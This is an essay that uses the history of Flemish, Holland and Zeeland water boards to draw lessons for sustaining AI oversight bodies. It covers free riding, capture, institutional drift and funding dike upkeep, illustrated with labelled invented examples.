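# What centuries-old water boards can teach about sustaining AI oversight

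## Why dikes are compared with AI oversight

A dike, or levee in American usage, is an embankment that keeps sea or river water off low land. In the Low Countries, water boards are responsible for dikes and drains. They are public bodies whose only task is to manage water in their area, and some are more than seven centuries old. In England, the Crown appointed commissions of sewers to order and enforce the repair of drains and sea banks. Some of these bodies kept the works in good repair for many generations, while others came to serve the people they should have supervised, lost sight of their task, or let the banks decay.

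AI oversight bodies are organisations that test, inspect or supervise the developers of advanced AI, or that hold power over the developers' safety decisions. They have almost no track record. Few specialist government institutions for AI existed when Stix (2021) wrote *Foundations for the Future* for the people who would found them. Keeping such a body funded, competent and honest for decades while nothing terrible happens is a separate problem from founding it, and people who live behind dikes have worked on that problem for centuries.

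### How low land stays dry

A polder is low land that dikes enclose and drainage keeps dry. The dike stops water from outside, but rain still falls inside, so someone has to drain it. Flevolands Geheugen's *Water management of a polder*, a page from a Dutch regional history site, divides the drainage into three parts. Open ditches or buried pipes take water off the fields. Larger drains and canals collect it, with weirs to control the level. The last part is the outlet, which is either a sluice or a pumping station. A sluice is a gate in the dike that opens at low tide, when the water outside is lower than the water inside, and shuts before the tide returns. A pump can lift water out at any tide.

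The people of this coast first coped with floods by living on artificial mounds. Between about 1000 and 1250 they turned to dikes, according to Flevolands Geheugen's *Water management and polders in the Netherlands Part II*, and also began to drain the western peat bogs on a large scale. Drained peat sinks because air oxidises it. *Pressurized drainage can effectively reduce subsidence of peatlands* (Hoekstra, van Schie and van Hardeveld, 2020) describes this process today. Dairy farmers need firm ground, so water managers periodically lower the water level to keep up with the sinking surface, and the sinking continues. As the land sinks relative to the sea, a gravity sluice has less and less time to run at each low tide, and a polder may eventually have to replace it, a problem that Flevolands Geheugen's *Subsidence in polders* discusses. So a polder gets harder to keep dry even if its managers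 make no mistakes.

The dikes wear out too. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Why Inspection?* lists eroding banks, rusting metal closures, burrowing animals and worn-out pumps as causes. *The significance of failure modes in the design and management of levees* (Simm, Wallis and colleagues, 2012) separates three stages of failure. Deterioration is slow and includes settling, drying out and erosion inside the bank. Damage is quick, and an outside event such as a flood usually triggers it. Breach is the collapse that can follow. Engineers can plot a dike's probability of failure against the height of the water. Deterioration shifts that curve, so a flood the dike would once have survived becomes dangerous. Repairs can't wait for a storm warning, which gives a few days' notice, because long dikes take far longer to strengthen.

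Even the Dutch have not finished strengthening their dikes. *Hoogwaterbeschermingsprogramma* (2026), a January 2026 letter to the Dutch parliament from the Minister of Infrastructure and Water Management on the flood protection programme, reports that 1,400 km of dike need strengthening, of which 230 km now meet the legal standard. The deadline is 2050 and costs are rising faster than inflation. The backlog shouldn't all be read as neglect, because the standards have changed as well as the dikes. The current standards date from 2017 and allow for growth in population and wealth up to 2050.

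### Why neglect is tempting

Upkeep costs money every year. The harm from skipping it is rare, often comes long after the decision, and may fall on somebody else. Simm and colleagues observe that a levee can stand for much of its life without facing the flood it is meant to withstand, which gives the people behind it a false sense of security. They also observe that managers tend to postpone maintenance where extreme floods are rare.

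The Pajaro River levee in California is a recent case. It was built in 1949, and people had known since the 1960s that it was inadequate. Local officials warned about it for years, but according to the Infrastructure Report Card's *Levees* (2025), an assessment by American civil engineers, the homes and businesses behind it were not worth enough to justify repair under the federal cost–benefit formula. The levee breached in 2023. The flood displaced thousands of people, destroyed or badly damaged 200 homes and cost the county's farms more than $450 million.

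Shared protection also tempts people to free ride, which means enjoying a good that others pay for. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a group may then produce too little of the good, or none at all. Mostert (2016), in *Between arguments, interests and expertise*, reports that Dutch polders on the sea front often had to maintain the sea dikes, while in many cases polders further inland that the same dikes protected paid nothing.

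An invented example shows how strong the temptation can be, even for people who have their own dike to look after. Suppose a dike has 20 stretches, each maintained by one landholder, and the land stays dry only if every stretch holds. If each stretch has a 0.98 probability of holding in a severe flood, independently of the others, the whole dike holds with probability 0.98^20, or about 0.67. Every landholder can point to a stretch that is 98% reliable, yet the polder is inundated in about one severe flood out of three. If each stretch instead holds with probability 0.999, the whole dike holds with probability of about 0.98. Over a century with four such floods, the weaker dike has about a 0.20 probability of surviving them all, and the stronger one about 0.92.

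Now suppose each farm is worth 1,000, a breach destroys all of it, and raising one stretch's chance of holding from 0.98 to 0.999 costs 50. If everyone pays, each farm's expected value rises by about 313, far more than the 50 each landholder spent. But a landholder who pays alone raises the chance that the whole dike holds by only 1.3 percentage points, which is worth 13 to that landholder and 13 to each of the 19 neighbours who did not pay. If the other 19 have already done their repairs, the last repair is worth about 19 to its owner, still far less than it costs. So each landholder does better by not paying, whatever the others do, and the chance that the whole dike holds stays at 0.67.

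The result depends on the numbers chosen, since every landholder would make the repair unprompted if it cost less than 13. The calculation also assumes that stretches of dike fail independently. Stretches of the same age and soil may instead hold or fail together, in which case the weaker dike's true chance of holding is somewhere between 0.67 and 0.98.

Economists have a more hopeful model of the same situation, which Brooks describes and then criticises in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. In 1983 Hirshleifer imagined an island, Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds part of the sea dike and the lowest part determines everyone's protection. With two inhabitants, building costs each person 1, and each receives a benefit of 2 if both build. Each then gains 1 overall, while a lone builder loses 1. Free riding gains nothing, because anyone who shirks is flooded too. However,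 the outcome is stable both when everyone builds and when no one does. A landholder who expects a neighbour to do nothing would waste money by working further on their own stretch.

Brooks objects that a careful landholder need not give up, because they can build a dike around their own land. That works, but it requires more dike in total. On a square island with two owners, separate protection takes five side-lengths of dike, while joint protection takes four.

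Which model fits better depends on how likely neglect is to cause a flood. On Anarchia, a missing stretch of dike makes a flood certain. A real stretch in poor repair will probably hold this year, so landholders can again free ride on their neighbours' work. In either model, it helps to have an inspector who checks every stretch and can make its holder repair it. Inspections give careful landholders a reason to trust their neighbours, and penalties make neglect less attractive to careless ones.

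### What AI oversight has to keep up

AI oversight has no banks to mow, but at least five things in it decay without attention.

An evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, can go stale even if the test itself doesn't change. This happens when models answer nearly everything correctly, when the questions leak into training data, or when models acquire abilities that the test's designers never thought to test. Old levees have the same problem. According to the Infrastructure Report Card, many American levees follow designs based on rainfall data that do not reflect the heavier and more frequent storms since the 1960s. But evaluations go stale faster. Dutch law calls for a review of the flood standards every 12 years, and the latest review, described in the minister's January 2026 letter, found that most stretches needed no change and 36 might. An evaluation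 suite reviewed only every 12 years would be worthless for most of that time.

An oversight body also needs skilled staff, whom frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models) also want to hire. It needs access to the models, preferably before release, and a developer that grants access voluntarily can narrow it later without announcing the change. It needs reports of incidents, which have to come largely from companies and users with reasons to keep quiet. And it needs power to act on what it finds, which may be hard to use if nobody has used it for many years.

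These parts resemble the stretches of a dike up to a point. Excellent tests achieve little if the testers cannot access the model or if nobody can act on a serious finding. But good incident reports can catch some of what the tests miss, while a sound stretch of dike does nothing for a broken one. The incentives look similar too. Checks take a developer's time and money now, the worst harms may be rare and come late, and each developer benefits from public trust that its competitors' care helps sustain. These comparisons are inferences from the structure of the two problems, not findings about how developers behave.

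### Capture and drift

An institution can stop doing its job even while it still has the money and skill to do it. Two terms from the study of politics and regulation describe how this happens.

Capture means that a public body comes to serve the interests of a group it should supervise or treat evenly. A drainage board could keep the levy low because its largest landowners prefer that. An AI evaluator could soften its conclusions because it depends on developers for access. Capture often works through conversion, which *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) defines as political actors redirecting an institution to purposes beyond its original intent. The paper's example is the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which Congress meant to break up business trusts. Corporations later persuaded federal courts to apply the same law to labour unions.

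In the broad sense, drift occurs when a body's work moves away from its purpose without anyone openly deciding to abandon that purpose. Political scientists mostly use the word for the narrower case of failure to adapt. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) defines it as a shift in the outcomes of a policy or institution that happens because nobody updated it as circumstances changed. For example, a minimum wage that is not indexed to inflation loses value as prices rise, and enforcement weakens when the number of inspectors does not keep up with the activity they inspect.

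The idea took shape in research on the welfare state. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, questioned whether most programmes' resistance to cuts meant that American social policy had been stable. Streeck and Thelen (2005), in their *Introduction* to *Beyond Continuity*, similarly complained that scholars tended to understate change or treat all of it as minor adjustment. German wage bargaining is an example of change that is easy to understate. Thelen (2009), in *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies*, found that its formal structure had hardly changed after years of attack, but its agreements covered noticeably fewer workers. Checking only whether the institution still existed would have missed this decline in coverage.

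Hacker, Pierson and Thelen describe drift as people deliberately keeping rules unchanged while the context changes. Galvin and Hacker allow for deliberate blocking but do not require it, since policymakers may simply lack the votes or have other priorities. This looser definition suits dikes and AI better, because a sea bank or a test can become outdated without anyone wanting it to. Deliberate drift still matters because it can substitute for capture. A group that gains from a weak overseer can get much the same result by blocking updates as by taking control of the overseer, and blocking updates attracts less notice.

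### Four questions for every case

No known study directly compares water boards with AI oversight bodies, so the comparison is an argument that has to be tested against the history. It would fail if the boards that lasted survived because of something AI oversight cannot have, such as members who live behind the dike. To keep the test fair, this report applies the same four questions to every institution, old or new.

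*Who pays?* A legislature can authorise spending without providing the money. In 2022 the US Congress renewed its authorisation of $54 million a year for the National Levee Safety Program. But according to the Infrastructure Report Card, the only money Congress has appropriated for the program since fiscal year 2021 is a total of $29.5 million for the national levee database.

Inspection has to reach every stretch of a dike and lead to repair. Only about 31% of American levee systems have had a risk assessment, and more than a third of the country's levees have no known owner, so nobody can be ordered to repair them.

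Seats on the board may go to those who pay, those the works protect, those the board regulates, or experts. Stix warns that institutions are hard to change once they exist, so the first allocation of seats may long outlast the circumstances that justified it.

A water board that sets its own levy, inspects its own works and judges its own performance can neglect all three tasks for years before a flood reveals it. Someone outside the board must therefore be able to inspect the dike and intervene before it fails.

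## The Flemish water boards, 1230–1570

By about 1280 the water boards of coastal Flanders had a regular tax, paid workers and written accounts, but they still lost a great deal of land. The historian Tim Soens reports in *Explaining deficiencies of water management in the late medieval Flemish coastal plain* that 45 parishes disappeared between the end of the thirteenth century and the end of the sixteenth in Zeeland Flanders, the strip of land south of the Western Scheldt estuary that now belongs to the Netherlands. At least sixteen severe storm surges caused large floods along the coast of the southern Low Countries between 1280 and 1570, about one every 18 years. The historian Gottschalk's catalogue of floods classes only one seventeenth-century surge, in 1682, as catastrophic.

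Soens blames the boards more than the weather. In his account, people who lived elsewhere gradually took over paying for the dikes, and spending followed their interests.

### From spades to a land tax

Flemings built dikes, drains and sluices in the tenth and eleventh centuries without water boards. Each landowner had a legal duty to maintain a particular stretch. Local magistrates, called aldermen, inspected the work and punished neglect. Separate organisations for water appear in the records from the 1230s. By the 1270s they had a name, *wateringen*, and their own officers. Around 1560 there were 128 of them in the Brugse Vrije, the rural district around Bruges. The smallest covered perhaps five or ten hectares and the largest more than 17,000.

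In principle, a general assembly of landowners decided all the main questions. It elected two to five landowners as sluice masters (*sluismeesters*), who ran the works with the help of a clerk-treasurer. Dike aldermen (*dijkschepenen*) judged disputes, ordered the collection of the tax and inspected the dikes and drains.

The tax was the *geschot*, a uniform charge on each unit of land. Owners had two or three weeks to pay, and the board used the money to hire day labourers or contractors for water management. In *De spade in de dijk?*, which draws on 526 surviving annual accounts from before 1571, Soens (2009) thinks ownership explains why Flanders changed from labour to tax early. During the thirteenth century, townspeople and religious houses acquired more and more of the coast and leased it out for cash, and owners who lived in Bruges preferred paying a tax to doing the work themselves.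 A tax also had practical advantages, because separately maintained stretches soon differed in quality even under careful inspection, and a sluice is hard to divide into plots. But other regions had the same difficulties, and Holland changed to a tax much later.

The tax dealt with one weakness of individual duties, because landholders who maintained their own stretch no longer depended on their neighbours to do the same. It also made everyone's safety depend on the tax rate, and therefore on whoever controlled it.

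The title of Soens's book, "the spade in the dike?", refers to how landowners who could not pay for repairs could give up their land, which they signalled by planting a spade in the dike. Under this right of abandon, the count of Flanders could also expropriate anyone who failed to pay. He usually let one or more large landowners take charge of the repairs, levy the necessary taxes and keep the land of anyone who defaulted.

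### How the largest payers took control

The clearest evidence for the change in ownership comes from Oude Yevene, a board of about 3,530 hectares near Oostburg. Soens found 41.4 landowners per 100 hectares there in 1388 and 14.3 in 1550, the steepest fall in his sample. The number who owned five hectares or less fell from 1,289 to 303. By the middle of the sixteenth century, 28 owners held 45% of the land. At Romboutswerve, near Damme, the number of landowners per 100 hectares fell from 35.9 in 1456 to 18.4 in 1545. In the polders of the large Blankenberge board, where ownership was already concentrated by 1513, it fell only from 8.1 in that year to 7.1 in 1560.

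Most of the new owners lived elsewhere. In the Moerkerke board, east of Bruges, religious institutions and townspeople held 76.5% of the land in 1530 and let it on short leases. In the neighbouring district of Furnes, tenants on such leases farmed more than 90% of the polder land by the middle of the century. The owner paid the *geschot* and had the right to take part in the assembly, so a tenant who lived behind the dike had no formal say in how well the board maintained it.

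Paying in cash also hurt the small owners who remained. A smallholder could mend a dike when there was little farm work, but finding money within three weeks was much harder, especially after a flood or a failed harvest. Between 1383 and 1410, owners in Oude Yevene had to pay the equivalent of more than 200 litres of wheat per hectare in about one year out of three. For a time smallholders could earn some of this back by working for the board. The Blankenberge board paid for 23,788 days of unskilled labour in 1354–55. In the years Soens sampled, it paid for an average of 7,386 days a year between 1285 and 1408, and 1,476 between 1478 and 1569. The drop partly reflects a switch to contractors, so it doesn't measure how much less work the board did, but it does show that less of the money went to day labourers on the board's own payroll. When landowners on the island of Kadzand commissioned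 a new dike in 1500, most of the contractors came from other regions.

The assembly, which represented the landowners, declined as well. At Blankenberge it often met four to seven times a year in the fourteenth century to inspect the works, settle disputes, audit the accounts and approve large investments. In the sixteenth century it very rarely met more than once a year, and the sluice masters consulted the "principal" landowners instead. In the middle of that century, the Reigarsvliet board gave its small landowners only a pittance at a nearby inn while the notables dined. Soens takes this as a fair sign of the small landowners' standing. The dike aldermen, who did the board's inspecting and judging, also lost importance.

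The great landowners did all this while holding few board seats. Of the 58 townspeople who owned land in Moerkerke in 1530, only three ever served on its board, while at least 19 of the 34 owners who lived in the village did. A list of officers would therefore have suggested local control. The same wealthy villagers held office repeatedly, and the Van Wulpen family did so on and off from 1427 to 1528. A sluice master's official pay was only about 36 days' wages for a skilled worker, but the post also brought local standing, contracts to hand out and contact with absentee owners whose land or tithes he might want to lease. Such men had little reason to press those owners for a higher tax.

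In the winter of 1564–65, ice and a storm damaged the dikes of the Gaternisse board in Zeeland Flanders. The sluice masters hurried to repair the dikes and raised some of them. When the largest landowners saw the bill, they judged the work unnecessary and the price exorbitant. In 1566 they forbade the board to start even emergency repairs without their approval, although gathering owners who lived in Bruges and elsewhere took a long time.

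### What the accounts show about spending

Soens converted the Blankenberge budget into days of unskilled labour to see what the taxes bought. The yearly budget was worth about 58,000 days at the end of the thirteenth century and often reached that level until the 1350s. It averaged 11,300 days in the fifteenth century, about four fifths less.

The fall is partly due to higher wages after the Black Death. Measured in wheat, the tax rose during the fourteenth century and was high around 1400. But both measures show low spending in the later fifteenth century, and Soens puts the lowest point between 1450 and 1530. By then the board also had to pay for more of the upkeep, including all the roads and drains. Spending did not clearly recover until the seventeenth century.

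The decades from 1450 to 1530 were fairly calm, and owners used the calm to cut spending to its lowest level on record. Boards now had to estimate their costs before the annual assembly, but the estimates covered only the most necessary upkeep, and in practice larger improvements were delayed until the next flood.

In *Floods and money*, Soens (2011) found that storms disrupted spending only briefly, while its long decline coincided with the crisis of the small farms. The tax also became steadier, with its yearly variation at Blankenberge (the standard deviation divided by the mean) falling from 83.8% in 1280–1350 to 40.4% in 1531–1580. An auditor might have welcomed this predictability, but it would not have shown whether the budget was large enough. Boards made little use of credit after 1300. When Blankenberge finally borrowed in 1570, interest was at most 71 Flemish pounds a year, against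 ordinary revenue of 944. It could probably have afforded to borrow for better dikes before a disaster.

Rents help explain the owners' reluctance. Between the late thirteenth century and the middle of the sixteenth, rent per hectare fell from the equivalent of 500–650 litres of wheat to 150–200. Landlords rarely put more than 20% of their profits back into their land. At Blankenberge water management never cost more than 10% of the rent, but in Oude Yevene it cost 20–30% in normal years and more than 40% in bad periods. Each board had to pay for its own dikes, so charges were highest on the most exposed land. Owners who held land in many places could give up the worst of it. By 1553 most religious institutions had left the Oude Land board on Kadzand. Where owners responded to high costs by cutting maintenance, floods became more likely and the land less profitable, which made further cuts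 tempting.

### Why an absentee might refuse a good investment

A careful, well-informed owner could still refuse to pay for a better dike. Suppose, using invented figures, that a charge of 1 per hectare each year cuts the yearly risk of a flood from 5% to 2%. A flood costs an absentee owner 20 per hectare in lost rent and repairs. It costs a resident owner 60, because the resident also loses crops, animals and a house. The charge lowers the risk by three percentage points, so on average it saves the absentee 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 per hectare a year, which is less than the charge, and the resident 0.03 × 60 = 1.8, which is more.

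If a flood costs the tenant on an absentee's land the other 40, the better dike is worth 1.8 per hectare, whoever owns the land. A board that counted all the losses would always levy the charge, but one controlled by absentees would refuse it.

A good objection is that tenants should be willing to pay more for safer land. In the example, the better dike is worth 1.2 a year to the tenant, so paying the charge would be profitable if the owner could raise the rent by more than 0.4. Rents did respond somewhat to danger. Soens suggests that the higher flood risk around the Western Scheldt held rents down there from the sixteenth century. So absentee ownership leads to neglect only if rents respond weakly or late, or if owners consider only the next few years' income.

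A frontier developer that pays for its own safety checks could be in the same position as the absentee, because other people would bear much of the harm from a serious failure. The objection about rents would also apply if customers pay more for a model they trust.

### Storms, peat, dunes and war

Soens (2013), in *Flood Security in the Medieval and Early Modern North Sea Area*, argues that coastal peasants often lost much of their claim to protection before the floods came. He offers this in place of the older explanation, an "Age of Storms" in which a colder and windier climate sent more surges down the North Sea in the later Middle Ages. The wider losses he describes include more than 110 villages in the Scheldt estuary in Zeeland, which disappeared between the later thirteenth and the early seventeenth century.

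Storms triggered the floods, but not every great storm led to one. A surge in November 1334 broke dikes all along the Flemish coast, and the damage was soon repaired. In *Economic inequality and institutional adaptation in response to flood hazards*, van Bavel, Curtis and Soens (2018) report that no causal link can be established between changes in storminess and the dates and places of coastal floods, though they acknowledge that they cannot control exactly for the storms. The sixteen severe surges were counted because they caused large floods, so the count reflects the state of the dikes as well as the weather.

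The boards treated peat digging as a private matter, though it did damage that no sluice master could repair. People dug peat on a large scale for fuel and salt making, and the digging and drainage together lowered the land. In the last quarter of the fourteenth century, people largely abandoned the main peat area of the Bruges district, near Aardenburg, and it became part of the Western Scheldt estuary.

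The dunes that sheltered the coast belonged to the count, who exploited them like the rest of his estates. Grazing wore down the vegetation, and rabbits, introduced at the end of the thirteenth century, escaped from their warrens and spread into dunes and dikes. In 1408 the count's officials put the permanent losses between Nieuwpoort and Kadzand at 3,025 hectares, some of it covered by drifting sand rather than water. A board could lose land this way even if it kept its own dikes in perfect order.

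The most damaging single episode came in 1488, when the sea took seven parishes and between 11,000 and 13,000 hectares around the Braakman, an inlet of the Western Scheldt. Historians mostly attribute this loss to the civil war, in which armies flooded land on purpose and small breaches went unrepaired.

Poor technology is a weaker explanation, since boards often failed to adopt suitable techniques that already existed. *Seawalls at Work* (2019), a study of the North Sea coast before 1800, also finds that seawalls differed mainly in how labour and capital were organised, not in technique or outside pressure.

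### When the land was actually lost

Timing is the hardest test of Soens's argument, and the evidence on timing comes from his later work with van Bavel and Curtis. The table combines their account of ownership and losses with the spending figures from Soens's book.

| Period | Ownership | Spending | Permanent losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1250–1350 | Absentees buy much land from peasants | High | Limited |
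| 1350–1425 | Stable, with peasants owning 50–60% | High in wheat, falling in days of labour | Severe, above all in 1375 and 1404 |
| 1425–1570 | Absentees' share rises to 60–70% | Low, especially 1450–1530 | Few, apart from 1488 |

The worst losses came while peasants still owned at least half the land and the boards were spending heavily, which suggests that absentee owners and low budgets were not the main cause. In the last period, under austerity, dikes broke often, but owners recovered most of the land. The floods of 1530–1532 covered about 14,500 hectares east of the Braakman, and all but 8 or 9% of that was soon dry again, mainly thanks to money from Antwerp merchants.

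van Bavel and colleagues therefore make a different claim. They argue that unequal ownership is not dangerous in itself, and that trouble comes when ownership changes and the rules for upkeep do not change with it, or the reverse. In their view the cash tax suited the absentees of 1300. After the Black Death it suited the coast less well, because wages were high and small owners had to find the tax by selling grain at low prices. A return to labour duties would have helped them, but they lacked the political power to get it.

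They tested this on two other regions. One was the river area of Guelders, where nobles and religious houses owned about four fifths of the land throughout. Between 1440 and 1520, when many family farms shared the leases and tenants did part of the dike work themselves, the records show only five breaches, none serious. Then large tenants pushed out small ones. The Gini coefficient for leased land, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has it all, rose from 0.74 in 1456 to 0.85 in 1550. Landowners invested in drainage mills, which raised output, but neglected the dikes. Between 1520 and 1560 there were ten serious floods.

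Northern Groningen kept the old labour duties, which had worked well for farmers who owned their land. In the seventeenth century townspeople bought much of the land and left the duties to their tenants. Farm prices fell after 1650, other farmers gave up their holdings, and some of those who stayed became responsible for ten or more sections of dike. A flood in 1686 killed about 1,600 people in the province, and another in 1717 killed about 2,300. Conditions improved when tenants gained long-term fixed rents and a real part in running the dikes, especially after 1750. A tenant with a fixed rent keeps the benefit of a safer dike, so these tenants had the same reason to invest as the resident owner in the invented example.

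Guelders shows that absentee ownership did not always bring floods, and Groningen shows that labour duties were no safer than a tax once the owners had changed. The broader theory is harder to test, because if the outcome helps to decide whether the rules fitted the society, almost any flood can count as a sign of poor fit. Guelders, for example, had severe floods between 1400 and 1440, soon after it reorganised its upkeep. Van Bavel and colleagues attribute these to the transition, partly because the same system worked well afterwards.

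Accounts and decisions like the one at Gaternisse are strong evidence that large Flemish landowners kept spending low, but the evidence that low spending caused the great losses of land is much weaker.

### Nobody outside with a reason to act

The boards might have done better if someone outside them had enforced a standard or required safer areas to help exposed ones. The count of Flanders had the authority to do this but little reason to, because dikes cost money and brought him only indirect income. He mediated disputes when the parties asked. A few of his officials tried and failed to bring the boards' finances under central control. The aldermen of the Brugse Vrije, who heard most complaints about the boards, were often large local landowners themselves.

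Neighbours could demand a great deal in return for help. Around the middle of the sixteenth century, after 150 years of difficulty, the larger boards next to Gaternisse agreed to take over its dikes on condition that its owners gave up all their land. In a few places the Habsburg rulers, who had inherited the county, did make a wider area contribute, but only after a major flood, as on Kadzand after the floods of 1530–1532.

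The boards were very durable, and some still existed when the French Revolution reached Flanders. Soens attributes their survival to the groups they benefited, not to their care of the land. Large owners got low taxes, village elites got power, and governments could leave the dikes to the boards. Meanwhile, the people who lived behind the dikes had less and less say.

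## The water boards of Holland and Zeeland before 1800

The Hoogheemraadschap van Rijnland, the water board for the area around Leiden in Holland, counts its age from 1255 and still exists. Flemish boards were taxing landowners and hiring workers by about 1280, but inspection remained the main task of Holland's regional boards throughout the Middle Ages, according to Soens (2023) in *De teloorgang van het poldermodel*. Villages and farms maintained the dikes, and the boards checked their work and punished neglect.

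### A court for dikes

Much of Rijnland's water left through Spaarndam, near Haarlem, where a dam with sluices closed off the river Spaarne. In 1253 Count Willem II of Holland allowed a ship lock in the dam. Oud Leiden's *Hoogheemraadschap Rijnland*, a database of the board's early records that William TeBrake compiled, summarises the terms. Ships from Holland would pay a toll until the tolls had covered the cost of the lock. Other ships would go on paying for its maintenance, an early example of an earmarked levy, which funds only one task.

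Two years later the count promised not to make a new water passage at Spaarndam, or to alter the dam, the sea dike and two other works, without the counsel of the *heemraden*, the board's members. In the Latin text in Oud Leiden, the promise covers future heemraden as well as those then in office. A charter of Count Floris V, apparently from 1286, added a yearly inspection of the dam by the heemraden and the dike reeve (*dijkgraaf*), who was the count's bailiff. As Oud Leiden summarises it, the heemraden named their own successors and the count had six weeks to take their oath. These terms protected the board from the count, but they gave landholders less protection from the board, since a board that picks its own members can easily shut out others.

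Legal historians once credited the counts with founding such boards. Milja van Tielhof's *Consensus en conflict* (2021), a history of Dutch water management from 1200 to 1800, argues that the counts of Holland only confirmed boards that already existed. But historians still disagree about who initiated them. Van Tielhof (2023), in *Discussies over zes eeuwen waterbeheer en samenleving*, points to two boards where researchers have reconstructed land ownership. In the Alblasserwaard, in the river area of Holland, the nobleman Willem van Brederode held nine scattered lordships and founded the board by contract with other nobles. In Groningen, Aduard Abbey owned land north and south of the city that could drain properly only through a regional scheme.

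Soens thinks that free farmers took the lead, because they supplied the labour and the money, and that the abbot and the nobleman were at most their spokesmen. Van Tielhof replies that no record shows farmers taking the initiative, though nobody could have forced them to build works they thought useless. If she is right about the two founders, their scattered land helps explain why they took the lead. Each village had to make concessions, but Brederode stood to gain from the whole scheme, so he had a reason to organise it that no single village had.

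### How a board enforced repairs

A board first had to make each landholder responsible for a particular stretch of dike. It assigned stretches in proportion to the land they held, a rule that Soens finds from Flanders to Friesland from the thirteenth century onward. A drawing of 1789 shows numbered posts marking the stretches on the river dike at Ochten, in Guelders. The duty went with the land. In the 1420s, Rijnland and the heirs of Vrank van Zanen disputed the supply of earth at Spaarnwoude. According to Oud Leiden, the heirs had the land's obligations because they owned it.

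The inspection round, or *schouw*, came next. The dike reeve and the heemraden went along the dike and exchanged set questions and answers about its condition. Most of this ritual later disappeared along with the labour duties, often without a trace in the records.

A landholder who had neglected a stretch of dike could expect a fine, and the board could hire others to do the repair and charge the landholder. Another penalty was for the inspectors to lodge on the spot, eating and drinking at the landholder's expense, until the landholder had mended the dike.

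The invented dike with 20 stretches, described earlier, helps to explain why it worked for inspectors to stay until a repair was finished. A repair there costs 50 but is worth only 13 to a landholder whose neighbours do nothing. If a fine replaced the repair, it would have to exceed 37 to make repairing the better choice, or 74 if inspectors caught only half of all neglect. When inspectors stay until the work is done, the landholder has to spend the 50 anyway and also pay for their meals, so neglect saves nothing once they arrive.

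Rulers also had to stop people from damaging the defences they relied on. From the thirteenth century, authorities on the Dutch coast planted beach grass to hold the dunes together. *Dune protection and environmental law in late medieval Zeeland*, on the Leiden Medievalists Blog, describes rules against villagers who harmed the dunes.

None of these measures helped when a landholder had no money. The last resort was to give up the land, which Flemish owners did by planting a spade in the dike. In the decades around 1700, many farmers around the Diemerdijk, near Amsterdam, gave up their land because of the cost of the dike. The dike still needed the same upkeep, so each departure left others with more to pay.

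### Why the boards took over the work

From the fifteenth century, more and more boards did the maintenance themselves and taxed landholders for it, as Flemish boards already did. This change, called *gemeenmaking* ("making common") in Dutch, was very uneven, and some regions kept their assigned stretches until the nineteenth century.

Rijnland had accepted money in place of duties before that. Under a charter of 1363, which Oud Leiden summarises, landholders south of Woerden whose land drained into the river IJssel could buy themselves out of their duties at Spaarndam for 10 Flemish groats per *morgen* (about 0.85 hectares). The other Woerden landholders paid 5 and stayed responsible for two sluices there. In 1451 the board freed the residents of Hogeveen from its charge per morgen because they had paid 60 English nobles. Oud Leiden reports that the heemraden had invested this money in land.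 An endowment like this can provide a steady income, but the board can no longer ask those residents for more when costs rise.

The wider change came about partly because the land kept sinking. By the fifteenth century, according to *The Institutional Evolution of the Dutch Water Board Model* (2009), fields stood waterlogged for much of the year, and people introduced windmills to pump them dry. A windmill, like a sluice, is hard to divide into stretches for different people to maintain. Farmers were also specialising and producing for the market, which left them less time for dike work. Soens and van Tielhof agree that boards took over maintenance only where farming had become commercial enough.

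Landholders argued over whether dike maintenance should become a common responsibility. At Putten, in Guelders, some objected in 1611 that their forefathers had measured out the dikes among themselves. Near Doesburg, at the end of the seventeenth century, townspeople who had bought land wanted to raise cattle, which required different water management. They apparently got the dike made common against the wishes of the local farmers. Van Tielhof did not find that townspeople generally imposed the change on farmers. She suspects that many commercially minded farmers also wanted to be rid of the work.

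A board with its own workforce could keep the whole dike to one standard, and boards adopted stricter accounting from the towns. But they lost the personal involvement of the many people who had maintained a stretch and watched the inspectors judge it. A less visible loss was some of the board's independence as an inspector. It had no reason to excuse a farmer's bad work, but once it hired the contractors, it was partly inspecting its own decisions. An AI evaluator that also built safeguards for the models it tests would have the same conflict.

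### Making inland villages pay

As the ground sank, a dike that had once protected a small coastal community came to protect a much larger district behind it, but the coastal farmers still had to maintain it. Disputes over making a dike a common responsibility often arose because inland landholders had never paid for its upkeep and did not want to start.

Van Tielhof's *Forced Solidarity* (2015) examines how people in the hinterland came to pay for coastal defences along the North Sea. According to Soens's summary, Van Tielhof found that this required a sufficiently developed rural economy, a hinterland large enough to provide real help, and a higher authority that pressed for the change. A flood often forced the decision.

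An example with invented figures shows why inland owners might refuse to help pay for a sea dike until there is a crisis. Suppose the dike costs 2,000 a year and protects 500 hectares on the coast and 4,500 inland. If everyone shares the cost, each hectare pays 0.40. If the coast pays alone, each coastal hectare pays 4. If coastal land earns 5 per hectare before dike costs, its farmers are still better off paying than leaving, and the inland owners are protected for free. Now suppose erosion raises the cost to 3,000. Paying alone would cost the coastal farmers 6 per hectare, more than their land earns, so they leave. The inland owners must then pay about 0.67 per hectare, although sharing with the coast would have cost them 0.60.

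So even selfish inland owners should share the cost of the dike just before the coastal farmers abandon it. But the inland owners can't easily tell when that will be, because the coastal farmers have an incentive to plead poverty early. They may also neglect the dike for years before they abandon it.

At Bunschoten, on the Zuiderzee coast of Utrecht, every substantial widening of the group that paid came after an outsider arbitrated. The arbitrators were an abbot (1301), the bishop who ruled Utrecht (1409), a marshal, who was the area's highest official (1467), and a commission of the provincial States (1603). Rijnland also widened its group of contributors. Canon van Nederland's *Canon van Rijnland* lists the start of contributions from the whole district to the Spaarndam dike among the main events in the board's history.

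According to Van Tielhof, the authorities lacked the power to impose much of this reform, so they supplied ideas, structured the negotiations and offered subsidies. She thinks this weakness helped the reforms last, because landholders who had agreed to a change seldom tried to undo it. German princes more often demanded such reforms, and several failed. Some reforms also failed in Holland, where West Friesland set up a single board for its ring dike in 1405 and again in 1436, without success either time.

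Soens doubts that farmers always needed an outsider. In the fifteenth century the flood-prone Riederland, on the border of Groningen and East Friesland, several times obtained money for its dikes from a wide surrounding area. He concedes that most of his counterexamples are medieval. They show that communities could share costs widely without a strong state, but later boards faced larger differences in wealth and duties that had been fixed for centuries.

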